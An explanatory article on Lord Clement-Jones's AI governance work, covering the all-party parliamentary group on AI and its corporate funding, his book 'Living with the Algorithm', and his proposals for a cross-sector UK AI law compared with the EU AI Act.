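# Lord Clement-Jones on AI governance: the parliamentary group on AI, "Living with the Algorithm" and the case for binding law

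## Who is Lord Clement-Jones, and what does the parliamentary group on AI do?

Lord (Tim) Clement-Jones is a British solicitor and Liberal Democrat politician who speaks for his party on science, innovation and technology in the House of Lords, the unelected upper house of Parliament. He chaired the Liberal Party from 1986 to 1988, its last two years, and has been a life peer in the Lords since 1998. Technology policy became his main focus in 2017, when, according to UK Parliament's *Parliamentary career*, he took on the party's digital brief on 9 June and the chair of the new Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 29 June. He led that committee until March 2018. He has held his current brief since February 2023, and also sat that year on the Lords committee on AI in weapon systems.

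He was a founding member of the parliamentary group on AI at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, and he has worked as a consultant to the Council of Europe's committee on AI. He is also a paid consultant on AI policy to DLA Piper, the international law firm whose London office he managed from 2011 to 2016, and he declares that interest in debates. Since 2025 he has chaired the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, which collects royalties for writers and so has a stake in the dispute over training AI on copyright work.

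### What a peer can and cannot do

A peer can question ministers, speak in debates and propose changes to government bills. If the elected House of Commons rejects those changes, the Lords can delay most bills for about a year but cannot block them permanently. A select committee is an official committee of Parliament that takes evidence and publishes reports, and the government has to reply to them. The government can reject a committee's recommendations, and the committee that Clement-Jones chaired could not carry out its recommendations itself.

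Peers can also introduce private member's bills, which are bills from members who are not ministers. These rarely become law without government support, largely because the government controls most of the time in the Commons. Two that Clement-Jones introduced in the Lords became law, both with government support. The Tobacco Advertising and Promotion Act 2002 banned most tobacco advertising, and the Live Music Act 2012 let small venues put on live music without a special licence.

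An all-party parliamentary group (APPG) has less formal power than any of these. It is an informal cross-party group of MPs and peers with a shared interest. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence APPG*, a web page that copies the official register of such groups, states that they "have no official status within Parliament". An APPG can hold meetings in Westminster, invite speakers and publish what they said, but it cannot summon a witness, oblige a minister to answer it or put a bill before either house.

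Britain has no general AI act. Successive governments have relied on point-of-use regulation, under which existing regulators oversee how organisations in their sectors use AI, and AI developers have no general duty. In May 2023 Viscount Camrose, then the Conservative minister for AI, described this approach to the APPG on AI as a stack of layers (speech printed in Big Innovation Centre's *Industrial Policy & Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). The bottom layer was existing regulation, to be reused wherever possible. Above it were principles specific to AI, then a function that would watch for new risks and run a "sandbox" for testing what rules new systems need, and finally work with other countries. He disliked the description "light touch" and said the aim was to avoid hasty rules that the government might later regret. At a meeting of the group in February 2024, the government's side reported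 £10 million to improve regulators' ability to handle AI and an end-of-April deadline for regulators to set out their plans (APPG AI, 2024). The European Union instead passed its AI Act in 2024, a single law for the whole economy whose duties grow stricter with the risk.

### The group and its officers

The APPG on AI is slightly older than the Lords select committee, though some accounts reverse the order. The group first entered the register on 29 March 2017, three months before the committee began work. The group's secretariat dates its founding to January 2017, after an extraordinary general meeting in 2016.

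Clement-Jones has co-chaired the group since 2017, always with an MP from the governing party. The first was Stephen Metcalfe, a Conservative, who left the Commons at the 2024 election. Allison Gardner, a Labour MP, had taken over by October 2024. *APPG Register Changes*, a comparison of successive editions of the register by the charity mySociety, lists Gardner as the group's contact in June 2025. The group's June 2026 brochure, *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence*, still names her and Clement-Jones as co-chairs. The vice-chairs are Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, and Lord Ranger of Northwood, a Conservative peer. Two unaffiliated peers hold honorary posts, and the brochure lists 30 more MPs and 13 more peers as members.

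The group promises at least six evidence sessions a year. In 2026 it has covered AI agents and artificial general intelligence (January), the government's AI Growth Zones (March), nuclear fusion to power data centres (April, jointly with the APPG on fusion energy) and British dependence on American AI companies (May). For the May session, the organisers asked whether Britain's approach to regulation was too vague and what Britain might learn from the EU's.

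The Big Innovation Centre, a London think tank led by Professor Birgitte Andersen, has run the group's secretariat from the start. It organises the programme, publishes the results and manages relations with outside partners. Parliament does not appoint secretariats for informal groups such as this one, though the centre describes itself as "appointed by the UK Parliament" in the 2024–25 brochure, APPG AI's *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence*.

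An advisory board meets four times a year to comment on the programme and help the officers set strategy. In 2026 it has 20 members. Thirteen come from companies and professional firms, including Meta, BT, Santander and Deloitte, and four are academics. The others come from the British Standards Institution (BSI) and two organisations concerned with the risks of advanced AI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Future of Life Institute.

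### Who pays for it

The group has no direct financial benefits on record. Outside organisations pay the Big Innovation Centre, and the group registers the centre's work as a benefit in kind. The first payers, in January 2017, were Barclays, Deloitte, PwC, KPMG, the law firm Olswang, BP and Oxford University. Microsoft and Oracle are in the 2020 list but are not in the next year's. Deloitte is in every list that names the payers.

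For the year from 21 October 2024 the group registered a benefit worth between £90,001 and £91,500, according to mySociety. Nineteen organisations paid for it:

| Kind | Payers, October 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Technology and telecoms | AMI Limited, BT Group, Capgemini, Cognizant, Duolingo, Favom, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Uptitude |
| Finance, law and consulting | CMS, Deloitte, Ernst & Young, Osborne Clarke, Santander, WindWorkX |
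| Universities, public and non-profit bodies | British Standards Institution, Brunel University London, Centre for the Governance of AI, Innovate UK, Queen Mary University of London |

All 19 also had a seat on the advisory board, according to the 2024–25 brochure. The board's only other member that year came from Onfido, an identity-checking company that was not among the payers. The group has not published the terms on which it offers seats, but the close match suggests that seats and payment were linked. DLA Piper is not on any of the lists. Queen Mary is on the latest one, and Clement-Jones was chairing that university's council in June 2025.

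By 23 February 2026 the entry had lapsed and the group showed no registrable benefits, though the Big Innovation Centre was still its secretariat. This may just be late paperwork. In February 2026, for instance, the APPG on adult social care registered a benefit that had begun the previous October. mySociety's comparison of the May and June 2026 registers shows no change for the AI group.

### One meeting, from witnesses to brief

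On 5 June 2025 the group held a breakfast on the House of Commons terrace with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, which was marking its fortieth anniversary. The secretariat and the ICO jointly organised the event, which addressed how privacy could "power the AI revolution". Big Innovation Centre's *How can Privacy Power the AI Revolution?* (2025) contains a transcript of the whole event.

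Butler opened by warning about medical AI trained mostly on data from white men. The Information Commissioner, John Edwards, then launched the ICO's new strategy on AI and biometrics, in which the ICO promised a statutory code of practice for organisations that deploy AI and closer scrutiny of police use of facial recognition.

Clement-Jones spoke next. He welcomed the strategy and listed where AI-based biometrics were spreading, including at borders and in policing, recruitment, age checks and cashless payments. He thought these uses raised serious concerns about proportionality, accuracy and public acceptance. His main point was that privacy is "a precondition for sustainable AI adoption", because people who do not trust a system will not accept it. He added that businesses need data protection law to be clear and predictable, and said he had argued for protecting public trust through successive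 data protection bills. He did not call for an AI act, but he was speaking as a co-chair welcoming a guest, so his remarks are a poor guide to how far he would go in legislation.

Four witnesses followed. Lewis Keating of Deloitte cited his firm's finding that only half of citizens trust organisations to use AI responsibly. Tamara Quinn of the law firm Osborne Clarke talked about "hyper-personalisation", the use of detailed real-time profiles to tailor services to one person, and asked for rules that would curb manipulation without overburdening business. Amit Kumar of Santander wanted regulation based on particular uses, since a chatbot that summarises a script carries different risks from one that composes its own answers. The last witness was Jonny Hoyle, a social worker at North Yorkshire Council. When he asked to see the official files that record part of his own life, he received boxes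 of badly redacted paper, and he thought AI could help people in that position make sense of their histories. He compared good regulation to the brakes on a racing car, which make it safe to drive fast.

Deloitte, Osborne Clarke and Santander were all funding the secretariat at the time, and Quinn sat on the advisory board. Only the council worker came from outside this group.

The Big Innovation Centre published the result that month as a 40-page "Parliamentary Brief" made up of edited speeches, a summary of each and a closing statement by Andersen. It has no list of recommendations. (Its introduction also gives the wrong date and room, apparently carried over from a privacy session planned for 12 May.)

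The May 2023 brief on industrial strategy is more ambitious. Five witnesses spoke after Camrose, and the secretariat drew seven recommendations from the session, the first of which was a common regulatory framework for AI. In a survey beforehand, 57% favoured putting policy and regulation first. The secretariat did not publish the number of respondents, but every percentage in the survey is consistent with a total of 21 people.

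### What influence the group has

The secretariat's claim that the group is "the only permanent, authoritative voice" in Parliament on AI is hard to accept, because APPGs come and go and official committees have also taken up AI. Clement-Jones was vice-chair of another APPG, on digital regulation, which dropped off the register in April 2026 and which Parallel Parliament's *Digital Regulation and Responsibility APPG* lists as possibly defunct. A new group on data and emerging technologies registered the same month. Among the official committees, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned government officials on AI governance in November 2023, according to its *Oral evidence* (2023).

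The group does have access to ministers and regulators, who come to its meetings, and the ICO chose to launch a strategy at one of these meetings. People also move between the group and more powerful posts. Camrose was briefly a vice-chair in February 2023, shortly before he became the minister. Metcalfe and Butler both sat on the Commons committee that took evidence in November 2023, and Gardner joined it in October 2024.

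The published briefs do not link a clause of any act to the group, and the record suggests that it did not change the government's position on the main question of whether to give AI principles legal force. At the 2023 session Zoe Webster, then AI director at BT, asked the government to put the five principles of its AI white paper into statute. Nine months later the government's side returned to the group and described a system that still relied on existing regulators. The meetings may have shifted opinions in ways that no document shows.

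### The worry about outside money

Businesses have an obvious reason to pay for APPGs, since these groups meet in Parliament under the names of MPs and peers, and few members have the staff to run one alone. Complaints about this are not new. Powerbase's *All Party Parliamentary Group*, a page on a wiki about lobbying, cites a press report by Sam Coates headed "How business pays for a say in Parliament". The AI group's secretariat uses similar terms on its web page, Big Innovation Centre's *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (APPG AI) Secretariat*, where it invites "industry partners" to join and tells them they will have a chance to influence the regulatory landscape for years to come. It also says there that it has always followed guidelines on lobbying and transparency.

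The rules rely mainly on disclosure. A group has to register benefits worth more than £1,500 from one source in a year, and if a consultancy or think tank runs the secretariat, the entry should name whoever pays for it. In 2023 the Commons tightened the rules by limiting each group to four officers and barring foreign governments from funding secretariats. Fifteen of the AI group's officers stepped down on the same day that December.

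Disclosure has still been incomplete. The AI group's entries for 2018 and 2019 list only the Big Innovation Centre, not its backers. The APPG on data centres registered its secretariat but did not name who paid for it until 29 May 2026, when it added Google and ARK Data Centres. Five of the 11 supporters acknowledged in the AI group's July 2023 brief are missing from the register's list for that year, perhaps because they joined late or gave too little to require listing. Even a complete entry gives only a combined total for all payers, and no rule requires a group to explain how it chooses its witnesses.

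None of this proves that the funding led to a softer line on regulation. Webster asked for statutory principles, and BT was paying for the secretariat by the following year. Kumar told the privacy breakfast that regulation was good. But most witnesses at both sessions came from companies that sell, use or advise on AI, and few spoke for the ordinary people affected by it.

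## What does "Living with the Algorithm" argue?

In *Living with the Algorithm* (Unicorn, 2024), Clement-Jones argues that good regulation helps AI to spread. The book has ten chapters and 160 pages. Coran Darling, an AI specialist at DLA Piper, helped him to write it, as Sinclair (2024) notes in a review and interview for the accountancy body ICAEW, also titled *Living with the Algorithm*.

Clement-Jones told the podcast Tech Tomorrow that he wrote "Living with the Algorithm" partly out of frustration with politicians, in the last government and this one, who see regulation as the enemy of innovation. He wanted to show policymakers what useful rules would look like before they wrote any. He also wanted to tell the boards of companies that buy AI but do not develop it that they "needed to get their act together".

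In the introduction to *Living with the Algorithm*, Clement-Jones calls himself a "cautious optimist" and lists uses of AI he welcomes, such as fraud detection, personalised tutoring and medicines tailored to individual patients. The introduction is less alarming than the book's subtitle, *Servant or Master?*, and its epigraph from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, "We should regulate AI before it regulates us".

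### The argument from trust

*Living with the Algorithm* begins with the claim that AI differs from earlier technologies. Clement-Jones grants that inventions have upended societies before. Benz began selling cars in 1886, and by 1912 London had more motor vehicles than horses. But he finds AI new in its complexity and the speed of its arrival. In *AI regulation does not stifle innovation*, Clement-Jones (2025) adds that AI is potentially more autonomous than earlier technology and more opaque in how it reaches decisions, with a greater effect on jobs and creative work.

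These features create risks to people's rights and safety. He argues that if nobody manages these risks, the public will stop trusting AI. That would slow adoption and undo much of the work of people trying to show its benefits. He thinks many organisations that could use AI are holding back because they do not know who would be liable if it went wrong, where the ethical limits lie or whether the public would accept it. He concludes that well-made regulation speeds up adoption, because clear rules on matters such as bias, privacy and transparency would settle those doubts.

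Clement-Jones had already made this argument in *AI Strategy*, a 2022 Foundation for Science and Technology piece, where he wrote that regulation is "not necessarily the enemy of innovation". The same phrase appears in the book.

Clement-Jones wants rules that give companies the certainty they need about what the law will hold them responsible for, and that also earn the trust of customers, employees and citizens. Such rules are harder to design than rules that achieve only one. A law that capped developers' liability, for example, would give companies plenty of certainty but reassure almost nobody else.

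He also argues that the question of whether AI should do something, even if it can, comes before any question of regulation. He thinks an organisation should deploy AI only for individual or social benefit, never for the sake of automation. It should also keep control of a system through its whole life, including when it is taken out of service.

### Why he distrusts "innovation-friendly" rules

Clement-Jones warns that a focus on "innovation-friendly" regulation can mislead regulators and hinder effective governance, as Chng (2025) reports in *Book Review* for the Society for Computers and Law. He argues that regulators should first assess how much risk a use of AI carries, then put guardrails around the uses with the greatest effect on people.

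Oddly, the publisher's blurb promises "innovation-friendly approaches to regulation". This may be no more than marketing, but the two can be reconciled if innovation is a result of good rules and not their aim. A regulator that aims at innovation has a reason to drop any rule that companies complain about. A regulator that starts from risk would leave a film recommendation service mostly alone and pay close attention to a system that decides mortgage applications. (Clement-Jones mentioned both in an April 2026 talk reported by The Clapham Society (2026).)

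The warning was also aimed at the Conservative government, which called its AI white paper "pro-innovation". In a Lords debate in March 2024, Clement-Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL] Debate*, spoke of its "timidity".

Lord Clement-Jones thinks the world needs common standards for the design, risk assessment, testing and audit of AI systems, according to *Living with the algorithm* (2024), a notice from Airmic, an association of risk managers. For him, the main unsolved problem is how far the law should make such standards compulsory, which countries have not agreed on. In the meantime, he wants everyone involved to make their different standards work together.

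### Democracy, public services and creative work

The chapter on democracy and free speech seems to be mainly a survey. According to Chng, it covers how AI has contributed to disinformation and what various countries are doing about it. Chng does not report any remedy that Clement-Jones himself proposes.

Clement-Jones takes a firmer position on public services. According to Chng, he argues that an automated system can do immense harm across a population even when it does not make the final decision alone. He is concerned about discrimination, breaches of privacy and loss of access to justice.

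The same chapter covers live facial recognition, on which he had already proposed a law. In *AI technology urgently needs proper regulation beyond a voluntary ethics code*, from around 2020, Clement-Jones objected to the Metropolitan Police's plan to use the technology widely. He cited a University of Essex analysis of six police trials, in which he said 80% of the system's matches were wrong. His private member's bill would have imposed a moratorium, followed by a review of the technology's accuracy and its effects on equality, human rights and data protection. Parliament would then have decided whether to ban it or allow some uses with safeguards. Proposing a law was a change of approach for him, since the Lords committee he chaired had mostly favoured voluntary ethics codes.

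The book's chapter on intellectual property, whose title refers to "Rewarding Human Creativity", examines how AI unsettles established ideas of ownership. In the same spirit, Clement-Jones later said in a May 2025 keynote, excerpted by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), that rights holders should get a return when developers train models on their work, that developers should have to declare what they train on, and that people should know when AI is copying a human performance.

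### Junior professionals

In the chapter on skills, Clement-Jones worries about a "potential hollowing out of professional skills" and asks how young professionals will gain experience if AI does much of the work. He gave Sinclair an example from corporate deals. A junior associate used to learn by working through the data alongside senior colleagues. When AI processes the data, the associate loses the practice and the time with those colleagues.

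More recent figures show a similar pattern. Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI has fallen by about 13%, according to Allwork.Space's *The Future of Work Has a Compounding Entry Level Problem* (2026). Employment of older workers in the same sectors grew, according to the University of Bath's *AI could mark the end of young people learning on the job*. A general slump in hiring would also hit the young first, so the figures do not prove that AI is the cause. If AI is the cause, the problem starts earlier than his example suggests, with people who never get the junior job. He has since said much the same, and told Tech Tomorrow to expect "a very rough 10 years or so".

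Lord Clement-Jones's main remedy is education. The book covers digital skills, digital literacy and the exclusion of people who lack access to technology or data. In 2025 he said Finland, Estonia and the United Arab Emirates were among the few countries that take "digital citizenship" seriously enough. Education would help people understand AI, but it would not replace the junior casework through which lawyers and accountants learn judgement.

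### What boards should ask

Clement-Jones spent much of his career as a company lawyer, and his advice to boards is among the most practical in the book. He thinks directors need enough skill to understand what technology their company uses and how it manages that technology. Chng quotes some of the questions he wants them to ask, which come down to these:

- Where does the ethics of technology fit into the board's work, and how often do directors discuss it?
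- Which board member is accountable for it, and how do business leaders and technology specialists divide the responsibility?
- How much risk will the business accept from new technology, and how does it assess that risk?

Most of these are not original to him. The first two closely follow a list in the appendix to ICAEW's 2019 paper *New Technologies, Ethics and Accountability*, though the question about risk appetite is not on that list. He had recommended ICAEW's questions in an earlier article, Big Innovation Centre's *The rise of AI marks an opportunity for radical changes*. In it he also listed tools boards could use, including impact assessments and ethical audits, and asked whether oversight belonged with a company's audit and risk committee or a separate ethics board.

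By 2025 he had come to favour the existing structure. In an interview for CXOTalk's *When AI Goes Off the Rails*, he said that responsibility for AI risk should sit very close to the chief executive and the audit and risk committee. He doubted that many boards had arranged this yet, and worried that companies were adopting AI piecemeal to raise productivity without first assessing the risks.

Clement-Jones is especially wary of how companies buy AI. He told Tech Tomorrow that a board may end up with a black box if it just tells its technology chief to find something that will do the job. He wants buyers to know what data goes into a system and how the system weighs it, and he said that "retrofitting ethics" into an AI tool is impossible. This is too strong as a general claim, because developers can retrain a model or add restrictions after release. But customers usually cannot, so his advice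 to check before buying is sound.

Clement-Jones thinks good corporate governance should come before regulation for companies that only use AI. He thinks mainly developers need "pretty careful regulation".

### An example: a council buys a decision system

Suppose a council wants software to rank applications for social housing. Clement-Jones would first ask what the software is for. The council has a reason to go ahead if the software would get families in urgent need housed sooner, but not if the only aim is to automate the work.

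The council would next assess the risk. Housing decisions greatly affect people's lives, so this use calls for guardrails. The council would need to ask what data the supplier trained the system on, since past decisions may carry biases. His bill on public-sector algorithms, Hansard's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]* (2024), would make an impact assessment compulsory.

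The council can then write its requirements into the contract. Chng picked out the book's short discussion of procurement rules and contract clauses as ways to ensure the quality of AI systems. The clauses might require the supplier to explain how the system weighs each factor, to allow audits and to correct faults. The European Commission has published model clauses of this type. Sanchez-Graells explains in *Final EU model contractual AI Clauses available* that they pass duties from the EU AI Act down to suppliers.

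The problem remains even though a housing officer would probably make the final decision. If the council handles 10,000 applications a year and the software wrongly marks down 3% of them, 300 households start at a disadvantage. The officer can correct only the errors they notice, and they are unlikely to notice them without seeing the reasons for each ranking. The council would therefore have to monitor results after installation, tell applicants how it uses the software, and have a plan for withdrawing it.

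Contracts are the weakest of these safeguards. In *Some further thoughts on setting procurement up to fail*, Sanchez-Graells objects to "AI regulation by contract" altogether. An applicant is not a party to the contract and would usually have no way to enforce it. The council also has to police a product that it wants to use, and may know much less about it than the supplier does.

Campaigners were still asking for many of these protections two years after the book came out. Open Rights Group's *AI and the UK Public Sector* (2026) proposes impact assessments before deployment, regular audits, mandatory incident reporting and "sunset clauses", which end a system's use on a set date unless someone renews it.

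### What reviewers made of it

The reviews were friendly. Chng, a technology lawyer in Singapore, called the book "a jewel" for policymakers and regulators. He liked its chapter on tensions with China but wished the book were much longer, with deeper discussion of intellectual property, geopolitical tensions and how to reduce AI risks. In the Law Gazette, the journalist Joanna Goodman gave it four stars out of five and recommended it to innovators and policymakers, but warned that it is academic in style and not an easy read. Sinclair found it sober and "non-apocalyptic". He was writing for ICAEW, where Clement-Jones had sat on a faculty board until the year before.

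Chng's complaint about the book's length is fair. Goodman counted 42 pages of references, which leaves fewer than 120 pages for ten chapters, or about 12 pages each for subjects as large as copyright and the future of work. Clement-Jones admits in the book that it "has only scratched the surface".

Clement-Jones also discussed the book with people likely to be sceptical of regulation when the IEA, a free-market think tank, hosted him at its book club in May 2024.

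### Does regulation really raise adoption?

None of the three reviewers tests the book's main claim. To test it, researchers would need to compare the use of AI before and after a law took effect, both where the law applies and in similar places or industries where it does not. If adoption rose faster under the law, that would support Clement-Jones. Researchers could try this with the EU AI Act, using Britain as the comparison, though the result would be less clear because British companies that sell into the EU must also follow the act. They would also have to measure public trust separately, to find out whether trust or legal certainty had made the difference.

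The book does not appear to offer evidence for a link between governance and trust. In the introduction, Clement-Jones presents the link as his own view, and no reviewer mentions a study that measures it. In his May 2025 keynote he said there was "good evidence" that regulation can stimulate innovation, but in the passages Taylor Wessing published, he explains why this might happen without citing research. He has also pointed out that environmental rules encouraged cleaner technology. That is a reasonable precedent for rules changing what companies invent, but it does not show that rules lead more people to use those inventions.

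Others make the same claim with no more proof. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) asserts that properly designed regulation can speed adoption by raising public trust. Computing's *Business and policy leaders join peers in renewed call* reports that another speaker at a 2026 event where Clement-Jones spoke said businesses fear uncertainty, not regulation. Deloitte's finding, which the parliamentary group heard at its privacy breakfast, is evidence that public trust is low, but not that a law would raise it.

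Others are more wary of regulation. ICAEW's 2019 paper accepts that it may be necessary to build trust, but warns that regulating too soon can burden small companies and leave less chance to learn what a new service is good for. US Vice President JD Vance was blunter in February 2025, in remarks quoted by Fortune: "The AI future will not be won by hand-wringing about safety."

Clement-Jones's own remarks complicate the argument further. He told CXOTalk that people trust AI too readily because it seems human, and compared this to the faith in computer evidence that led the Post Office to prosecute innocent subpostmasters. If people already trust some systems too much, honest rules might make them more cautious and slow adoption. His proposed moratorium on live facial recognition would have stopped police from using it, at least for a time. The better argument for such a rule is that it prevents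 harm, whether or not it helps AI to spread.

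## What AI law does he want for Britain, and how close is it to the EU AI Act?

Clement-Jones wants one AI law for the whole British economy, with duties on both the companies that develop AI and the organisations that use it. But in *AI in the UK* (2018), the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which he chaired, concluded that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate". It preferred to leave AI to existing regulators, who knew their own sectors.

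The Law Gazette reported that the committee had heard conflicting advice. The Foundation for Responsible Robotics wanted immediate action to stop AI from perpetuating injustice. The Law Society advised waiting until it was clear whether the law had real gaps, and the law firm Kemp Little warned that a very specific law could be almost out of date by the time Parliament passed it. A Lords follow-up report in 2020 restated the committee's position, according to CMS's *AI in the UK*.

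### How his position changed

He moved towards legislation on the public sector first. According to UK Parliament, by November 2021 he had a bill before the Lords that would have required public authorities to assess the automated systems they bought or built, and would have created a minister for standards in algorithm use. The release of ChatGPT a year later seems to have influenced him too. In a 2025 interview, CXOTalk's *AI, Digital Assets, and Public Trust*, he said people had been struggling to catch up ever since, and that more autonomous AI agents made guardrails essential.

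He set out his present position most fully in March 2024, in a Lords debate on a private member's bill from Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer who had sat on the 2018 committee. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL] Debate*, Clement-Jones complained that the government had left sector regulators to oversee AI with no new powers and no lead regulator, and expected them to "somehow join the dots". He praised his old committee's contribution to AI policy but did not mention that the committee had also wanted to rely on those regulators.

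The Holmes bill would set up an AI authority to look for gaps between regulators and would put principles for AI into law. Organisations that develop or use AI would need an "AI responsible officer", though Holmes says this could be part of someone's job in a very small business. The bill passed all its stages in the Lords but fell when the government called the 2024 election. Holmes reintroduced it in 2025 and was still asking ministers for such a law in June 2026.

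### What he wants in the law

Clement-Jones called the Holmes bill "a really good start", but his own list is longer. From his speeches and interviews since 2024, the main elements are:

- risk-based regulation of both developers and users of AI, in the public and private sectors, with extra rules for particular industries such as finance
- common standards for assessing risk, testing, auditing and monitoring AI systems
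- a central authority to find gaps in regulation, with existing regulators still at work in their sectors
- a right for people to know when AI has made a decision about them, to understand it, to complain and to get redress
- a duty on developers to declare what they train their models on, and labels on AI-generated material
- "personality rights", which would protect performers and other artists from imitation
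- specific legislation for intrusive uses in the public sector, such as live facial recognition.

He also wants the law to cover more than catastrophic risks. In the March 2024 debate he said the government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park seemed to have addressed existential risks, and he listed other risks, including disinformation, child sexual abuse and the market power of large technology companies.

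Clement-Jones's plan relies heavily on standards. At a conference in May 2025, he recommended ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI (Hogg, 2025, *‘Complete nonsense’ to choose between AI innovation and regulation*). With more such standards, he said, "it won't matter quite so much how you regulate by jurisdiction". Navrina Singh, who runs the AI governance company Credo AI, replied that a company could not use the standard to find out what was happening in a particular use of AI. She has a commercial interest in saying so, but she is right that a management standard is limited, because a company can have excellent procedures and still sell a biased product.

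His book left open how far such standards should be compulsory. In July 2026 he asked ministers to follow Australia, which he said was adopting mandatory standards for AI (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

### His own bill on public authorities

Clement-Jones has himself drafted legislation for one part of this programme. According to UK Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]*, his bill would have required public authorities to complete an impact assessment of systems that make or help make decisions, and to meet transparency standards. Whittaker explains in *UK AI regulation* that the bill applied to buying such systems as well as using them.

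The bill also provided for an independent service to resolve disputes, according to Wiggin's *AI in the Public Sector*. This would matter to someone who had lost a benefit and could not afford to go to court. Clement-Jones knows the model well, since in 2025 he chaired Trust Alliance Group, which settles disputes between customers and their energy or telecoms companies.

He introduced the bill on 9 September 2024, and the Lords gave it a second reading on 13 December. Lord Knight of Weymouth, a Labour peer, welcomed it and urged his own front bench to address the issues another way if necessary (Hansard's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL] Debate* (2024)). According to Hansard, Viscount Camrose, by then speaking for the Conservative opposition, said his party strongly agreed with the bill's aims.

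The Lords passed the bill on 7 February 2025. It then had its first reading in the Commons, which is a formality. Westminster Brief's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]* shows no activity after that date. Unfinished private member's bills lapse at the end of a parliamentary session, and that session ended in spring 2026.

### How the EU AI Act works

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems into four tiers:

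- Unacceptable risk: the Act bans a short list of practices, such as social scoring and some kinds of manipulation. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025.
- High risk: this tier includes systems that help to decide who gets a job, a loan or a state benefit, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Suppliers must manage risks, check their data, keep records and design the system so that people can oversee it.
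- Limited risk: people must be able to tell that they are dealing with a chatbot or looking at AI-generated content.
- Minimal risk: everything else, such as spam filters, carries almost no new duties.

The high-risk rules are not yet in force. An amending law of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to publish the technical standards that suppliers will use to show compliance, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The law also prohibited more practices, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Companies whose systems were generating synthetic text, images, audio or video before August 2026 had until 2 December to meet the transparency rules for those systems, according to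 FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

Separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, began to apply in August 2025. Developers must document a model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of what they trained it on. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for large-scale risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

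| | What Clement-Jones wants | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | Risk-based, built on broad principles | Risk-based, with detailed duties for each tier |
| Who has duties | Developers and users | Developers and users, but mainly developers |
| General-purpose models | The same risk framework as other AI | Separate rules |
| Training data | Developers declare the data and content they use | Developers of general-purpose models publish a summary |
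| Live facial recognition | Specific legislation; he once proposed a moratorium | A ban on live police use in public places, with exceptions |
| Oversight | A central authority alongside sector regulators | National authorities, and the European Commission for general-purpose models |
| Standards | International, such as ISO's | European standards, which may draw on international ones |

### An example: software that ranks job applicants

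Suppose a supermarket chain buys software that ranks job applicants. British data protection and equality law already apply, but Holmes gives recruitment as an obvious example of a field with little or no regulatory cover. A rejected applicant may never learn that AI was involved.

Under the law Clement-Jones wants, both the supplier and the supermarket would have to assess the risk and submit to audits. The applicant could find out about the software, ask for an explanation and seek redress. His own bill would not have helped the applicant, because it covered only public authorities. If the employer were a council, the bill would have required it to complete an impact assessment and allowed the applicant to go to the dispute service.

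The EU AI Act lists hiring software as a high-risk use. From December 2027, the supplier will have to meet the high-risk requirements before selling it, and the supermarket will have to tell applicants about it and assign someone to oversee it.

The outcome for the applicant would be similar. The EU law is more predictable for the two companies because they can look up "recruitment" in a list. Clement-Jones told CXOTalk that he would define regulation by risks and outcomes, so that Parliament need not anticipate every kind of algorithm. His law would probably age better, but companies would have to wait for standards or guidance to learn exactly what it required, even though he says business needs certainty above all.

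### Where he agrees and disagrees with the EU

Clement-Jones wants rules that are "principles-based rather than overly prescriptive", as he put it in his June 2025 article, and not a copy of the EU Act. The article described the Act neutrally as one of several national approaches. He was more critical on CXOTalk, where he said that the EU had not got the Act "completely right" and called it "too disjointed" because it treats large language models separately. He thinks one risk framework should cover every form of AI.

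This criticism is only partly fair. Hiring software built on a language model is still high-risk under the Act. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models because their developers cannot know everything customers will do with them, so the developers' duties cannot depend on one use. Without similar rules, a British law would leave most of the burden on the supermarket, which is what Clement-Jones dislikes about point-of-use regulation.

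An audience member on the same programme asked whether Britain should side with the United States or the EU. Clement-Jones called this a false choice and said Britain was "rightly following its own path", but he wanted it to adopt much the same standards as the EU, the international standards bodies and NIST, the American standards body. So he favours shared standards rather than legal alignment. That would help exporters less than he suggests unless the EU accepts those standards, because a supplier is legally presumed to comply with the Act only if it follows standards that the EU has published in its Official Journal.

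### The case against, and his answers

Holmes secured a short debate on 4 June 2026 about whether Britain needed a cross-sector AI law. Most speakers thought Britain needed more regulation, and the transcript (Hansard, 2026) also contains the main objections.

Clement-Jones said Labour had promised binding regulation in its 2024 manifesto, and he accused the government of abandoning that commitment by 2026 without explanation. He asked why ministers would not now use their mandate to bring in a cross-sector law. But the promise, as set out in the King's Speech of July 2024, referred only to developers of "the most powerful artificial intelligence models", so keeping it would not have produced the law he wants.

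The government's planned regulating for growth bill would let companies test products in sandboxes, where some rules are relaxed under supervision. Clement-Jones supports sandboxes, but he feared that a successful trial could lead ministers to set the law aside permanently. On copyright, he said AI developers had already signed 274 commercial licensing agreements with content providers, which he took as proof that licensing is possible.

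Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replying for the government, said that AI has too many uses for one set of rules and that existing regulators understand the risks in their own markets. Holmes then asked what happens in a field with no competent regulator, which is the situation in the hiring example. She said that consistency is not always the most important principle, which did not answer his question.

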